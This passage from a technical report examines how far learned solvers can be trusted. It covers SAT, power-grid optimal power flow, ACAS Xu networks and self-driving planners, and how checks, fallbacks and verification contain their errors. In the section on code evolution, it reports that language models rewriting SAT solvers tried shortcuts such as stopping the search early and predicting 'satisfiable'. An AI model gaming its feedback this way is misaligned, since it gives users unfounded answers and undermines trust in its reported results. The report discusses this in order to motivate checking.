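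Models don't always abstain on the instances they are most likely to get wrong. In Verma's tests, Mistral Large 3 gave no readable verdict on 58% of the easy satisfiable formulas, compared with about 20% of the other formulas. It was right on about 90% of the easy ones it did answer. The two Llama models abstained on fewer than 0.5% of the formulas, even though most of their verdicts on unsatisfiable ones were wrong.

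### Length of reasoning

A long answer may mean that a model is struggling, and for DeepSeek R1 it often does. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted R1's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 93% for moderately short answers and fell to 44% for the longest. But for QwQ-32B and Qwen3, which usually write very long answers, an unusually long answer was at most a weak sign of failure.

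Very hard problems can also produce short answers, as *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported for puzzles near the point where accuracy collapsed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a similar drop in length when it split the Tower of Hanoi into stages, partly because each run ended at the first mistake, so an early mistake kept the total low. The average length per request was a steadier measure of effort.

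*Performative Thinking?* (2025) describes a maze test in which a small transformer writes out the steps of a classical search algorithm before giving a path through a 30 × 30 grid. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) compared the length of this writing with the number of steps the algorithm itself needs. On familiar kinds of maze, the two measures gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.98. On unfamiliar kinds, the correlation was 0.02. The study concludes that length reflects how unfamiliar a maze is more than how hard it is.

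Length is also a more reliable warning on some tasks than on others. In Althoubi's study, it separated right from wrong answers with a score of up to 97% on competition mathematics, but only 52% to 80% on multiple-choice questions. A company using length as a warning would have to set the threshold separately for each model and type of task, using instances with known answers. Reaching the token limit is a simpler warning. On Verma's dense formulas, Nemotron 3 Ultra was nearly always wrong when it reached the limit.

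## Learned optimizers in power grids, aircraft and road vehicles

Warning signals are most valuable where one wrong answer can overload a power line or cause a collision. For some neural networks designed for power grids and aviation, researchers have proved limits on how wrong the answers can be. Such limits are harder to prove for road vehicles' motion planners, so researchers mostly test these in simulated traffic. The networks in these studies are research prototypes. Grid operators use machine learning mainly for forecasts and paperwork.

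### What a grid operator optimizes

An electricity grid connects power plants to consumers through lines that meet at points called buses. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of choosing each plant's output so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, while every generator, line and voltage stays within its limits.

Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW). A distant plant sells power at €20 per megawatt-hour, but its line to the city can carry only 60 MW. A plant in the city charges €50. The middle row of the table shows the best solution, and the other rows show small errors in either direction.

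| Distant plant | City plant | Cost per hour | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MW | 43 MW | €3,290 | Within its limit |
| 60 MW | 40 MW | €3,200 | Exactly at its limit |
| 63 MW | 37 MW | €3,110 | 5% overload |

The best solution often lies exactly at a limit, such as the capacity of a power line. A small error in the wrong direction exceeds that limit and makes the solution look cheaper. If a neural network overshoots the limit by 3 MW half the time and undershoots it by 3 MW the other half, its average cost is exactly optimal, but half of its solutions overload the line.

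Grids carry alternating current, which follows nonlinear equations. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *ML-OPF-Bench*, a benchmark of learned methods, that this makes the full problem, AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF), NP-hard. Operators often solve a simplified version, DC-OPF, which treats voltages as constant and power flows as linear. Classical solvers find its exact optimum quickly, but Arowolo and Cremer (2025) point out in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* that the result never satisfies the full AC equations.

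Operators must also decide in advance which plants to run each hour, because many take hours to start. This problem, called unit commitment, is NP-hard too because of its on-or-off choices. According to *Operations Research Meets AI* (Tang, 2026), standard solvers need about 100 seconds to plan 72 hours even for a small test grid. Entrants in a current competition are trying to produce near-optimal schedules in about one second, using machine learning to help.

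Speed is the main reason to train a network for OPF. Arowolo and Cremer report that on a grid of 2,000 buses, a classical solver takes 84 seconds and their network takes 0.015 seconds. Operators solve the problem every 5 to 15 minutes, so the classical solver may be fast enough for a single solution. But examining 1,000 combinations of weather and demand would take it 23 hours, compared with 15 seconds for the network.

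The network usually receives the demand at each bus and predicts the plants' outputs. Software can cap a predicted output at the plant's maximum, much as the routing network's mask prevents repeated visits. Line flows and most voltages can't be capped this way because they follow from the physics of the whole grid.

### Average errors and proven worst cases

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to compute exact worst cases for such networks. They trained networks of 150 neurons on DC-OPF, with each consumer's demand anywhere between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so the network can be described exactly with one yes-or-no variable per neuron. They gave this description to Gurobi, an exact solver, to find the demand that causes the largest overload. Gurobi also proves that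 no other demand in the range is worse, which the searches for failures described earlier can't do.

The table shows the largest line overload in MW, averaged over five networks for each grid.

| Grid | Average over the test set | Worst of 100,000 samples | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

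On the 118-bus grid, the proven worst case is nearly 400 times the average and equals 12% of the grid's maximum demand. The average cost gap on that grid was 0.00%, so it did not reveal the problem. For the 57-bus grid, the method proved that the networks never overload a line within the tested range.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, where random samples rarely fall. If the demands of the 118-bus grid's 99 consumers are sampled independently and uniformly, the chance that all of them land in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Some of these combinations may never occur in a real grid, so a proven worst case can overstate the practical danger. But real demands don't vary independently. A heatwave can push most of them towards their maximum on the same afternoon, a case that such sampling would almost never produce.

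Venzke and colleagues found that a neural network is safer when it is used on a narrower range of demand than it was trained on. On the three grids they tested, leaving out 8 percentage points at each end of the training range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended the proofs to the full AC problem. An exact calculation is too slow for this problem, so they computed a range that is certain to contain the network's answer for every allowed demand. The range is usually wider than necessary, so the true worst case may be smaller than the proven limit. They also used a fast version of this calculation during training and penalized the network for any part of the range outside the grid's limits.

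The next table shows how far voltages could go outside their permitted band, as a fraction of the normal voltage. The neural networks in the table predict the voltage at every bus.

| Grid | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proven limit | New training: worst of 5,000 tests | New training: proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
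| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

With ordinary training, the true worst case on the largest grid could be anywhere between 0.01 and 53, a range so wide that it is almost no use to an operator. The new training narrows the range to between 0.05 and 0.35. That is still too high for a grid that must keep voltages within 5% or 10% of normal, and Giraud and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall further before wide use.

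The new training also made the largest network less accurate at individual buses. Measured bus by bus, its solutions supplied 84.9% of the right amount of power, compared with 89.5% after ordinary training. The figure for the whole grid was higher, at 98.7%, because surpluses at some buses cancelled shortages at others.

Proofs about cost have been done for slightly larger grids, but only for the simpler DC problem. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) covers grids of up to 1,354 buses and allows up to six hours for each proof.

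All these proofs assume a fixed grid and a fixed range of demand, so they no longer apply if a storm brings down a line or demand rises to 105% of the assumed maximum.

### Larger grids, lost lines and heavy loads

Arowolo and Cremer tested a network on grids of up to 2,000 buses, varying demand, generator costs and line properties. On the largest grid, its average cost gap was only 0.39%, and the average mismatch between power supplied and power needed at a bus was 0.004 units. But the largest mismatch in the test set was 100.7 units, about 25,000 times the average. One unit is normally 100 MW, so this error would be about 10,000 MW.

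*A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) covers grids of up to 9,241 buses. Its neural network reduced constraint violations by a factor of 6.7 compared with an earlier method. Most of the remaining violations involved limits on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth and helps hold up voltages. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness on a 118-bus grid. With 35,000 training examples, predictions had become more accurate overall, but reactive power was still the largest source of violations for every method they tested.

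Operators also have to keep the grid safe if any single line or generator fails. Each failure changes the equations, so a network trained on the intact grid has to solve a different problem. In Arowolo and Cremer's hardest test of this kind, on a 118-bus grid, the average cost gap rose to 6.9%. Adding just 100 of the most expensive failure cases to the training data reduced it to 1.4%. In *Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), training on failure cases reduced the proposed network's constraint error about sevenfold. These results suggest that developers can prepare a network for failures they know about in advance.

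The study of the 9,241-bus grid tested its neural network only on line failures for which the DC problem had an optimal solution and the equations were numerically well behaved. This may have excluded the failures that most endanger the grid, which would make the results look better than they should.

*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) simulates the loss of a power line without retraining the neural network. It adjusts the power entering the grid at the line's two ends and applies the original neural network repeatedly. However, the neural network only predicts the voltages that result from given plant outputs and doesn't choose those outputs.

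Moving to a larger grid greatly increased the error. Arowolo and Cremer trained a network on grids of 14 to 500 buses, and its cost gap on a 2,000-bus grid was 57%. Further training on 5% of the usual data for that grid reduced the gap to 0.47%.

Heavy load had the most severe effect. Liu and colleagues trained networks on a 118-bus grid under typical conditions and tested them on a congested version. The average error in plant output rose from 0.306% to 87.063% for the network that had ranked first under typical conditions. Networks trained with penalties for breaking physical constraints had violations about as large as the other networks did. Many of the failed solutions also appeared much cheaper than the optimum, as the overload did in the city example.

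This test changed the grid's operating limits as well as the demand, and a network that receives only the demand has no information about the new limits. Part of the 87% therefore comes from giving the network a different problem. When the variability of demand roughly doubled and nothing else changed, errors typically doubled or tripled. Only two methods kept violations low in the congested test. Both passed the network's answer to a classical optimizer that had the new limits, so the low violations were probably due mostly to the optimizer.

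The benchmark also included linear regression, one of the simplest prediction methods. Under typical conditions, no other method beat it on accuracy, cost, violations and speed all at once on any of the three grids. A utility that wants a fast approximation should therefore try linear regression before training a neural network.

### What grid operators use now

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, uses an AI tool called HyperQ to review applications for new power plants. The tool checks, for example, whether a developer has proved its right to use a site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), also mentions forecasting and outage planning as uses for AI, but rules out autonomous operation of the grid.

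ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lists two current uses of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, and the other detects unusual market prices. In 2025, California's grid operator began a trial of generative AI for managing outages, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025).

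Of the uses of learned optimization in these accounts, unit commitment is the closest to operational use. Argonne's *Artificial intelligence for improved grid operations and planning* describes a method that uses past solutions to solve the problem about 12 times faster. MISO, the Midcontinent grid operator, successfully tested an early version. Other work is at the competition stage. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents one such competition to transmission operators, alongside tools for alarms and weather.

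Forecasting tools can cause bad decisions even when a classical solver makes the final choice. If a forecast puts evening demand 5% too low, the solver may find the best schedule for the forecast demand but leave a needed plant switched off.

### Which grid errors would come to light

An operator can check a proposed solution with a power flow calculation, which works out the voltages and line flows that the plants' outputs would produce. This exposes overloads and bad voltages before anyone acts on the solution. Sometimes the calculation finds no consistent state, which is an even clearer warning. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, this happened to 96.7% of one method's solutions on the 300-bus grid, and the violation figures for that method cover only the remaining 3.3%.

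Other errors appear hours later. A schedule can look fine in the morning but leave out a slow-starting plant needed for the evening peak. A solution can also stay within every limit on the intact grid but overload a second line as soon as one fails. Operators can find this weakness early by simulating each possible failure. Otherwise, they discover it only when a line fails.

A solution that respects every limit but costs 2% too much may never be noticed, just like a poor but valid delivery route. The extra cost can be substantial. Arowolo and Cremer cite an estimate that a 5% improvement in efficiency could save billions of dollars.

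### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a large table. The table's size led to a proposal to replace it with neural networks (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). The published proofs and counterexamples concern an early prototype of these networks, so they aren't evidence about any aircraft in service.

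The prototype has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. A network receives five numbers describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and it scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score marks the best advice.

Researchers have checked these networks against ten standard safety properties. Property 2 requires that "no turn needed" never get the worst of the five scores when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property. A violation is more likely to cause an unnecessary turn than a collision, but it shows that the networks don't always behave as their designers intended.

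An ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample, so its result doesn't show whether a network fails at one point or across a region. The same study therefore estimated the number of failures. With inputs rounded to three decimal places, it counted at least 23,547 violations of property 2 in one network.

Verification worked for ACAS Xu largely because its networks have only five inputs. Dividing each input range into ten parts gives 100,000 regions, which a computer can analyse one at a time. Doing the same for the 99 demands of the 118-bus grid would give 10⁹⁹ regions. Venzke and colleagues could still verify networks for that grid because the networks had only 150 neurons and the DC equations are linear. Even for ACAS Xu, the exact method in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) ran out of time on property 2 for three of the networks.

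The standard properties also cover only one piece of advice at a time, but a collision depends on the whole sequence, because each turn changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next piece of advice. Closed-loop verification checks the complete sequence. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gave the first sound guarantees of this kind for the networks, but could not complete a proof that the system is safe.

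Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions to check whether the networks' advice could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and they rounded the aircraft's states to make the analysis manageable. The system was still unsafe, so better sensors or faster reactions would not be enough to fix it.

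An operator would notice an unnecessary turn at once, but might not notice bad advice that leads towards a collision until the aircraft are already close. If the other aircraft happens to turn away, the operator may never notice it. Engineers could find some of these cases by replaying recorded flights and comparing the networks' advice with the original table's.

### Motion planners in simulated traffic

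A motion planner chooses a self-driving car's path and speed for the next few seconds. In an open-loop test, researchers compare its plan with what a human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan, so early mistakes affect what happens later.

nuPlan is the most widely used closed-loop benchmark. According to *Mosaic* (2026), nuPlan's standard set has 1,118 scenarios, each scored from 0 to 100. A collision that is the planner's fault sets a scenario's score to zero, while slow progress or an uncomfortable ride only lowers it. The final score is an average, so a planner that drives perfectly in 80% of scenarios and crashes in the rest can score the same as one that never crashes but drives too cautiously everywhere.

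PDM-Closed is the usual rule-based competitor to learned driving planners. It proposes several paths along the centre of the lane, sets speeds with a simple formula for following other cars, simulates each proposal and picks the best. *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that many advanced learned planners struggle to match its reliability. Learned planners that only imitate human drivers often break safety constraints in closed-loop tests.

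*Dash2Sim* (2026) used road works reconstructed from dashcam videos to test whether learned planners do better in rare situations, where hand-written rules may not apply. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed beat all the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points, although it drove very conservatively. A version of the planner Pluto that combines a network with a rule-based safety mechanism scored highest. All the planners received the exact positions of surrounding objects, so the gap can't be due to poor vision. A real car would have perception errors as well.

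Part of PDM-Closed's advantage on nuPlan may come from the simulated traffic. In the benchmark's reactive mode, other cars follow the same simple formula that PDM-Closed uses to set its own speed. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with more realistic traffic, rule-based planners and a hybrid planner scored lower.

Tests of rare scenarios can also be biased against PDM-Closed. To build a hard test set, *VLMPlanner* (2025) first ran the PDM planner on 100 scenarios of each type. If researchers keep the scenarios where one planner does badly, that planner will do badly on the resulting test, and other planners may score better only because they have different weaknesses. According to *RAD-LAD*, some rare-scenario benchmarks also partly reflect PDM-Closed's inability to change its planned route. The road works test is more convincing because its scenarios came from dashcam videos.

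Rule-based planning may not be the best possible approach. *RAD-LAD* reports a new rule-based planner that replans its route and clearly outperforms PDM-Closed. *Mosaic* names GIGAFLOW as the best current learned planner and itself combines rules with learning. *SAH-Drive* (2025) also combines the two, aiming to use rules in ordinary traffic and a neural network in rare situations. This only works if the system recognizes a rare situation in time, and the road works results cast doubt on whether the network would then do better than the rules.

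Passengers in a real car would notice a crash or sudden braking immediately, but a fleet operator might discover excessive caution only after weeks of slow journeys. A plan that would have hit a pedestrian if she had stepped off the kerb may go unnoticed unless someone replays the scene with small changes.

### Incidents and audits

Accident records don't yet provide much evidence about learned optimizers in power grids. PJM and ERCOT don't describe any current use in which a neural network sets power plant outputs on its own. If no blackouts were traced to such networks, the main reason could be that grids hardly depend on them.

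Tracing an incident to a learned optimizer would also be difficult. If a power line overloads and fails on a hot afternoon, the cause could be the optimizer, the demand forecast or a faulty sensor. One expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Without a record of these things, investigators cannot determine whether the optimizer was at fault. Road accidents raise a similar problem because the planner, the cameras or the map can cause a crash.

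Some public authorities have begun to examine this dependence. An audit of New York utilities' use of AI warned of a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

Even a long record without failures could overstate an optimizer's reliability. An optimizer that runs every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, but consecutive decisions solve nearly the same instance, so they aren't 105,000 independent tests. A mild year may also include only a few days of heavy load, the condition under which the networks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark failed.

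## Designing a system that contains a solver's errors

Tests can't rule out wrong answers, so a designer should limit the harm each one can cause. That harm depends mainly on where the learned part sits in the system.

| What the learned part supplies | What an error costs |
|---|---|
| Advice to a complete solver | Time |
| An estimate that guides a planner's search | Time, and sometimes a longer plan |
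| The formal task for a planner | A valid plan for the wrong task |
| The code of a solver | Any kind of bad answer, unless something checks each one |
| The answer itself | The same |

### Advice to a complete solver

A complete SAT solver repeatedly chooses which variable to guess and which value to try first. These choices strongly affect how long it runs but not whether its answer is right, because the solver has to satisfy every clause or derive a contradiction. On the eight-clause formula, it would reach the same answer if it guessed *c* first instead of *a*. A network that guides these choices badly can only slow the solver down, although the solver may then fail to answer before a deadline.

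Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroBack*, trained a GNN to predict which value each variable should get. The network runs once, before the search, and takes 1.8 seconds on average on an ordinary processor. The leading solver Kissat solved 203 of 308 formulas from the 2022 SAT Competition with these predictions and 193 without them. For the competition's other 92 formulas, the network could not make predictions within its memory limit, so the system ran plain Kissat.

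*Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (Tönshoff and Grohe, 2025) uses a network to influence which variable a solver picks when it has to guess a value. Glucose and March, two classical solvers, normally pick the variable with the highest score under their own rules. The network gives each variable a weight, and the solver multiplies the variable's score by that weight. The table shows average solving times in seconds, including the time spent running the network.

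| Formulas | Glucose | Glucose with network | March | March with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, 400 variables, satisfiable | 598 | 187 | 7.27 | 5.51 |
| Random 3-SAT, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | 1,896 | 1,113 | 27.49 | 27.51 |
| Breaking a cipher, unsatisfiable | 162 | 65 | 467 | 169 |

The network made Glucose about three times as fast on the satisfiable random formulas. It didn't help March on the unsatisfiable ones, because running it took as much time as it saved. Choosing the right classical solver mattered more than adding a network to the wrong one. On the unsatisfiable random formulas, plain March was 40 times as fast as Glucose with the network, and on the cipher formulas, plain Glucose slightly beat March with the network.

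The gains also tend to shrink on large formulas. In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) used a network to suggest the order in which a solver should first consider the variables. This cut the solver's steps by more than half on some random formulas with up to 200 variables, but made no significant difference on formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition. They think one reason is that the solver's own rules soon overwrite the suggested order. This overwriting protects the solver from a bad network but also limits how much a good one can help.

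### Estimates for a planner's search

Many planners search with a heuristic function, which estimates how many steps remain from a given state. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write such functions in Python. For each domain, a model wrote 25 versions, and the researchers kept the one that did best on training tasks. With functions from DeepSeek R1, a simple planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 when it used a standard general-purpose heuristic. The functions cost less than a dollar per domain.

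About 8.5% of R1's functions crashed on every training task, as did 64.5% of those from a much smaller model. The selection step removed these. A function that runs but estimates badly can still waste time. In Floortile, the chosen function solved 4 tasks, compared with 10 for the standard one. But bad estimates can't lead to an invalid plan, because the planner applies only legal actions and stops only at a goal.

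A bad estimate can do more harm when the user wants the shortest plan. The usual method, A* search, continues from the state with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. If the estimate for a state on the shortest route is too high, the search may finish a longer plan first. The user then gets a valid plan with no sign that a shorter one exists. A* avoids this if the heuristic that produces the estimates is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the steps remaining.

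Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a proof of admissibility, which Lean then checked. The proof has two parts. The estimate must be zero at every goal, and no action may lower it by more than the action's cost. In the elevator domain Miconic, the heuristic is

2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers riding) + (other floors the elevator must visit).

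If two people wait on floor 3 to go to floor 5 and the elevator is on floor 1, this gives 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan also has six steps: two moves, two boardings and two exits. Each action can lower the sum by at most one, so the estimate is never too high, whatever the size of the building.

With these heuristics, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner that guarantees shortest plans. In three domains that had never been public, it solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Scorpion still did better in four of the ten competition domains. Producing a heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain.

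Each proof relies on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches and rejects any task that violates them. It rejected 3 of the 1,170 test tasks. Scorpion solved one of those three, so a system that passed rejected tasks to Scorpion would still have solved that one. The checks also exposed a mistake in a published Floortile task, which listed a tile as both occupied and clear. The proofs don't cover claims that a task is unsolvable, and they can't show that the formal model matches the real job.

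### Code for a whole solver

A language model can also rewrite the solver itself. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of five SAT solvers and let them revise it over 70 rounds, using formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition for feedback. On the 2025 formulas, the best new solver solved 347, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same computers. In *SolSearch*, Sheng and Huang (2025) report a similar but smaller success. They improved the widely used solver Z3 by 11% on a score that combines running time and unsolved formulas.

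New code can break any part of a solver, including the parts that keep its answers correct. Yu and colleagues therefore tested every version in two stages before measuring its speed. Each version first had to compile and run on 115 easy formulas. It then had to solve a larger set with known answers, and a separate program checked every assignment and every proof of unsatisfiability. In all, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, 4 failed the checks on answers or proofs, and 9 were much slower. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong verdict on the competition formulas.

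In early trials without a fixed set of rules, the models tried shortcuts such as stopping the search early and predicting "satisfiable". A solver with that change would resemble NeuroSAT, whose verdicts are often right but sometimes unfounded. Passing a test set doesn't prove that a solver modified by these models is correct on other formulas, so a company that uses one should keep checking its assignments and proofs after deployment. With those checks, a bug can leave a formula unsolved but can't lead the company to accept a false answer.

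### The formal task for a planner

When a language model translates a request into a formal task and a planner solves it, the model no longer has to search. This helps most when the model is weak at search. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a planner and several chances to correct its translation. Its success rate rose from 21% to 90% on a domain with depots and trucks, and from 49% to 100% on logistics. Gemini 3 Flash was already close to 100% on these tasks and did not improve. On meeting planning, where the main difficulty is satisfying constraints rather than finding a long sequence of actions, GPT-5.4 scored 85% alone and 81% with the planner.

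The risk moves to the translation, where an error can pass every later check. Two papers at ICAPS 2026, a conference on automated planning, tested whether translating in small steps reduces such errors.

Saraiva and Kirste let a model add objects, starting facts and goals to a task through calls to planning software in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*. The software rejects any addition that doesn't fit the domain, such as a fact about an object that the model hasn't declared. On 2,550 tasks, two open models got 6 and 15 translations wrong this way, compared with about 180 and 141 when they wrote the whole task file at once.

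The remaining errors were mostly missing or extra starting facts, which the software cannot detect if they fit the domain. They led to 2 invalid plans with one model and 12 with the other. The conditions were favourable because the tasks came from three textbook domains with ready-made domain files, and the descriptions followed templates.

Writing the domain file is harder. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) tested nine models on writing domain files for about 100 domains. When a model wrote the file in one pass, 32% of the files were free of formal errors. Building the file action by action raised this to 61–65%. After up to three rounds of error messages, the figures rose to 87% for the one-pass method and about 93% for the action-by-action method.

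A domain file without formal errors can still describe the wrong rules. The models reproduced preconditions less accurately than effects, probably because people describe what an action does without stating the conditions it requires. Since a company needs only one domain file for each kind of job, someone who knows the job should write or review it. A model can then write the thousands of task files.

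### Running a classical algorithm beside the network

When the network supplies the answer itself, a system can also run a classical algorithm on the same instance and keep the better valid answer. The result is never worse than the classical algorithm's, so any guarantee on the quality of that algorithm's answers also holds for the system, whatever the network returns.

For the travelling salesman problem, Nicos Christofides published an algorithm in 1976 whose tours are at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. It requires metric distances, which are the same in both directions and never get shorter by way of a third city. On an invented map, it works like this:

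1. Find the shortest network of links that joins all the cities, say 80 km. As explained earlier, this is never longer than the best tour.
2. Take the cities with an odd number of links in this network and pair them up so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, say 35 km.
3. Add these links, which gives 115 km. Every city now has an even number of links, so one round trip can use each link exactly once.
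4. Follow this trip but skip cities already visited. Suppose this shortens it to 108 km.

The pairing in step 2 is never longer than half the best tour. Following the best tour but skipping every city that doesn't need a partner gives a round trip through the remaining cities that is no longer than the best tour. Every second link of that trip forms one pairing of these cities, and the other links form another. The shorter of the two is at most half the trip. The total in step 3 is therefore at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 times the best tour.

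If the routing network returns a valid tour of 95 km, the system uses it. If the network returns a tour that is 190 km long or leaves out a city, the system uses the 108 km tour instead.

A cap of 50% is loose. Random insertion has no such guarantee, but its average gap on large random maps was only about 14%. A sensible system would also run an ordinary heuristic like this and keep the shortest of the three tours. The cap does not hold when travel times differ by direction, and the algorithm that provides it ignores delivery windows, so its tour may be invalid for a real van.

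For yes-or-no problems, the system can accept an assignment or plan from any source if it passes the check, but it should accept "no solution exists" only from a complete solver. If the learned solver and the complete solver share one processor equally, finding a solution takes at most twice as long as it would with the faster one alone.

### Decisions that can't be undone

Keeping the better of two answers works only if the system can compare them before anyone acts. A company that hires staff, buys equipment, or starts a power plant must commit before it knows what demand will be. Learning-augmented algorithms are designed for such cases and use a forecast but limit how far they follow it. Researchers evaluate these algorithms by the ratio of their cost to the lowest cost possible with perfect foresight. The worst ratio with a correct forecast is called consistency, and the worst ratio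 with any forecast is called robustness.

Suppose a firm needs an extra van for an unknown number of days, and buying one costs as much as hiring it for 100. Without a forecast, it can hire for 99 days and buy on day 100. It then never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. In 2018, Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar showed how to use a forecast here. The firm picks a number λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least 100 days, it buys on day 100 × λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ, if it still needs the van by then. This gives

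consistency = 1 + λ, robustness = 1 + 1/λ.

With λ = 0.5, the firm buys on day 50 if the forecast is for long use. If the forecast is right, the firm pays 149, for 49 days of hire and the purchase, when buying at once would have cost 100. If the need ends on day 50, it has still paid 149, almost three times the 50 that hiring would have cost. With λ = 0.2, the firm pays at most 1.2 times the lowest possible cost when the forecast is right and 6 times when it is wrong. Trusting the forecast completely achieves the lowest cost when it is right but puts no limit on the loss when it is wrong. The choice of λ should therefore depend on how often the forecasts have been wrong, which the tests in earlier sections can help measure.

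### Repairing an answer

Some systems repair an invalid answer so that it satisfies the constraints. If a network proposes an independent set of 500 nodes, but 20 edges join nodes in the set, a program can remove one endpoint of each edge from the set. At least 480 nodes remain, and the program can then add any node that has no neighbour in the set. The repair takes very little time, but the removals make the set smaller.

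This is easy because removing nodes never creates a new conflict. In SAT, changing a variable to satisfy one clause can violate others, so satisfying the last few clauses can be as hard as solving the formula from the start. The same is true of a roster with hardly any spare staff. A better approach for such problems is to give a complete solver the nearly correct answer as a first guess, as NeuroBack does.

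Power grids fall in between. If a proposed solution sends 63 MW through a 60 MW line, the operator can cut the distant plant's output by 3 MW and raise the city plant's by the same amount, if the city plant has 3 MW to spare. On a congested grid, a change in one place may overload another line, so the repair needs an optimizer, as it did in Liu and colleagues' congested test. Running the optimizer each time makes answers slower.

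A repair step can also hide a failing network. Because the repair makes every answer valid, the number of broken constraints stays at zero however bad the network becomes, and the only remaining sign is a worse objective value. The system should therefore record how much each repair changes the network's answer.

### Whether safeguards cancel the speed advantage

A learned solver is useful because it is fast. Whether checking and re-solving remove that advantage depends on how often the classical solver has to run, which happens only when a check rejects an answer. Suppose the invented company makes 10,000 decisions a day, the network takes 0.1 seconds per decision, the classical solver takes 10 seconds, and the checks take almost no time.

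| | Answers rejected | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Classical solver only | – | 28 hours |
| Network with fallback, ordinary day | 63 | 27 minutes |
| Network with fallback, tight day | 1,085 | 3.3 hours |

The system keeps most of its speed advantage even on the tight day. But the classical solver has 17 times as much work as on an ordinary day, so a company with only enough computing capacity for an average day would run out when it most needs the fallback.

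In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs that produce plans without search. The best setup solved an average of 82% of tasks across 17 domains, while a classical planner solved 95% with the same 45-second limit. On tasks that both solved, the programs were faster 97% of the time, and their plans were about 1.1 times as long. A system could run the program first, validate its plan, and call the planner only if validation fails.

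The objection is stronger when the worry is poor quality, because a validator accepts any valid answer, however far it is from the best. If a quick bound shows that the answer is close enough to the best, the system can stop there. Otherwise it has to run the classical solver too, and it loses the time it saved. For example, that loss doesn't matter to a grid operator who has five minutes per decision and a classical solver that takes 84 seconds. For 1,000 combinations of weather and demand, the operator could use the network to rank them and solve the 20 most worrying ones classically, which would take 28 minutes. The operator could also solve a few random ones in case the ranking is wrong.

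In other cases, the objection simply shows that the network isn't needed, as on the 1,002-city map where LKH-3 was both faster and better.

### An acceptance procedure

The company should settle the claim and the baseline before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. The steps that take little work and can end the project also come first.

1. State the claim in numbers: which instances, how good the answers must be, how often, and how fast. For example, "routes of 200 to 1,000 stops, in two seconds, within 3% of the best known tour on 99% of maps". Stop if nobody can say which instances the solver will receive or what a bad answer would cost.
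2. Fix the baseline. Run the simplest classical method and the best one, in their fast settings and with the same time limit. Stop if either already meets the claim, because the network would add risk for no benefit.
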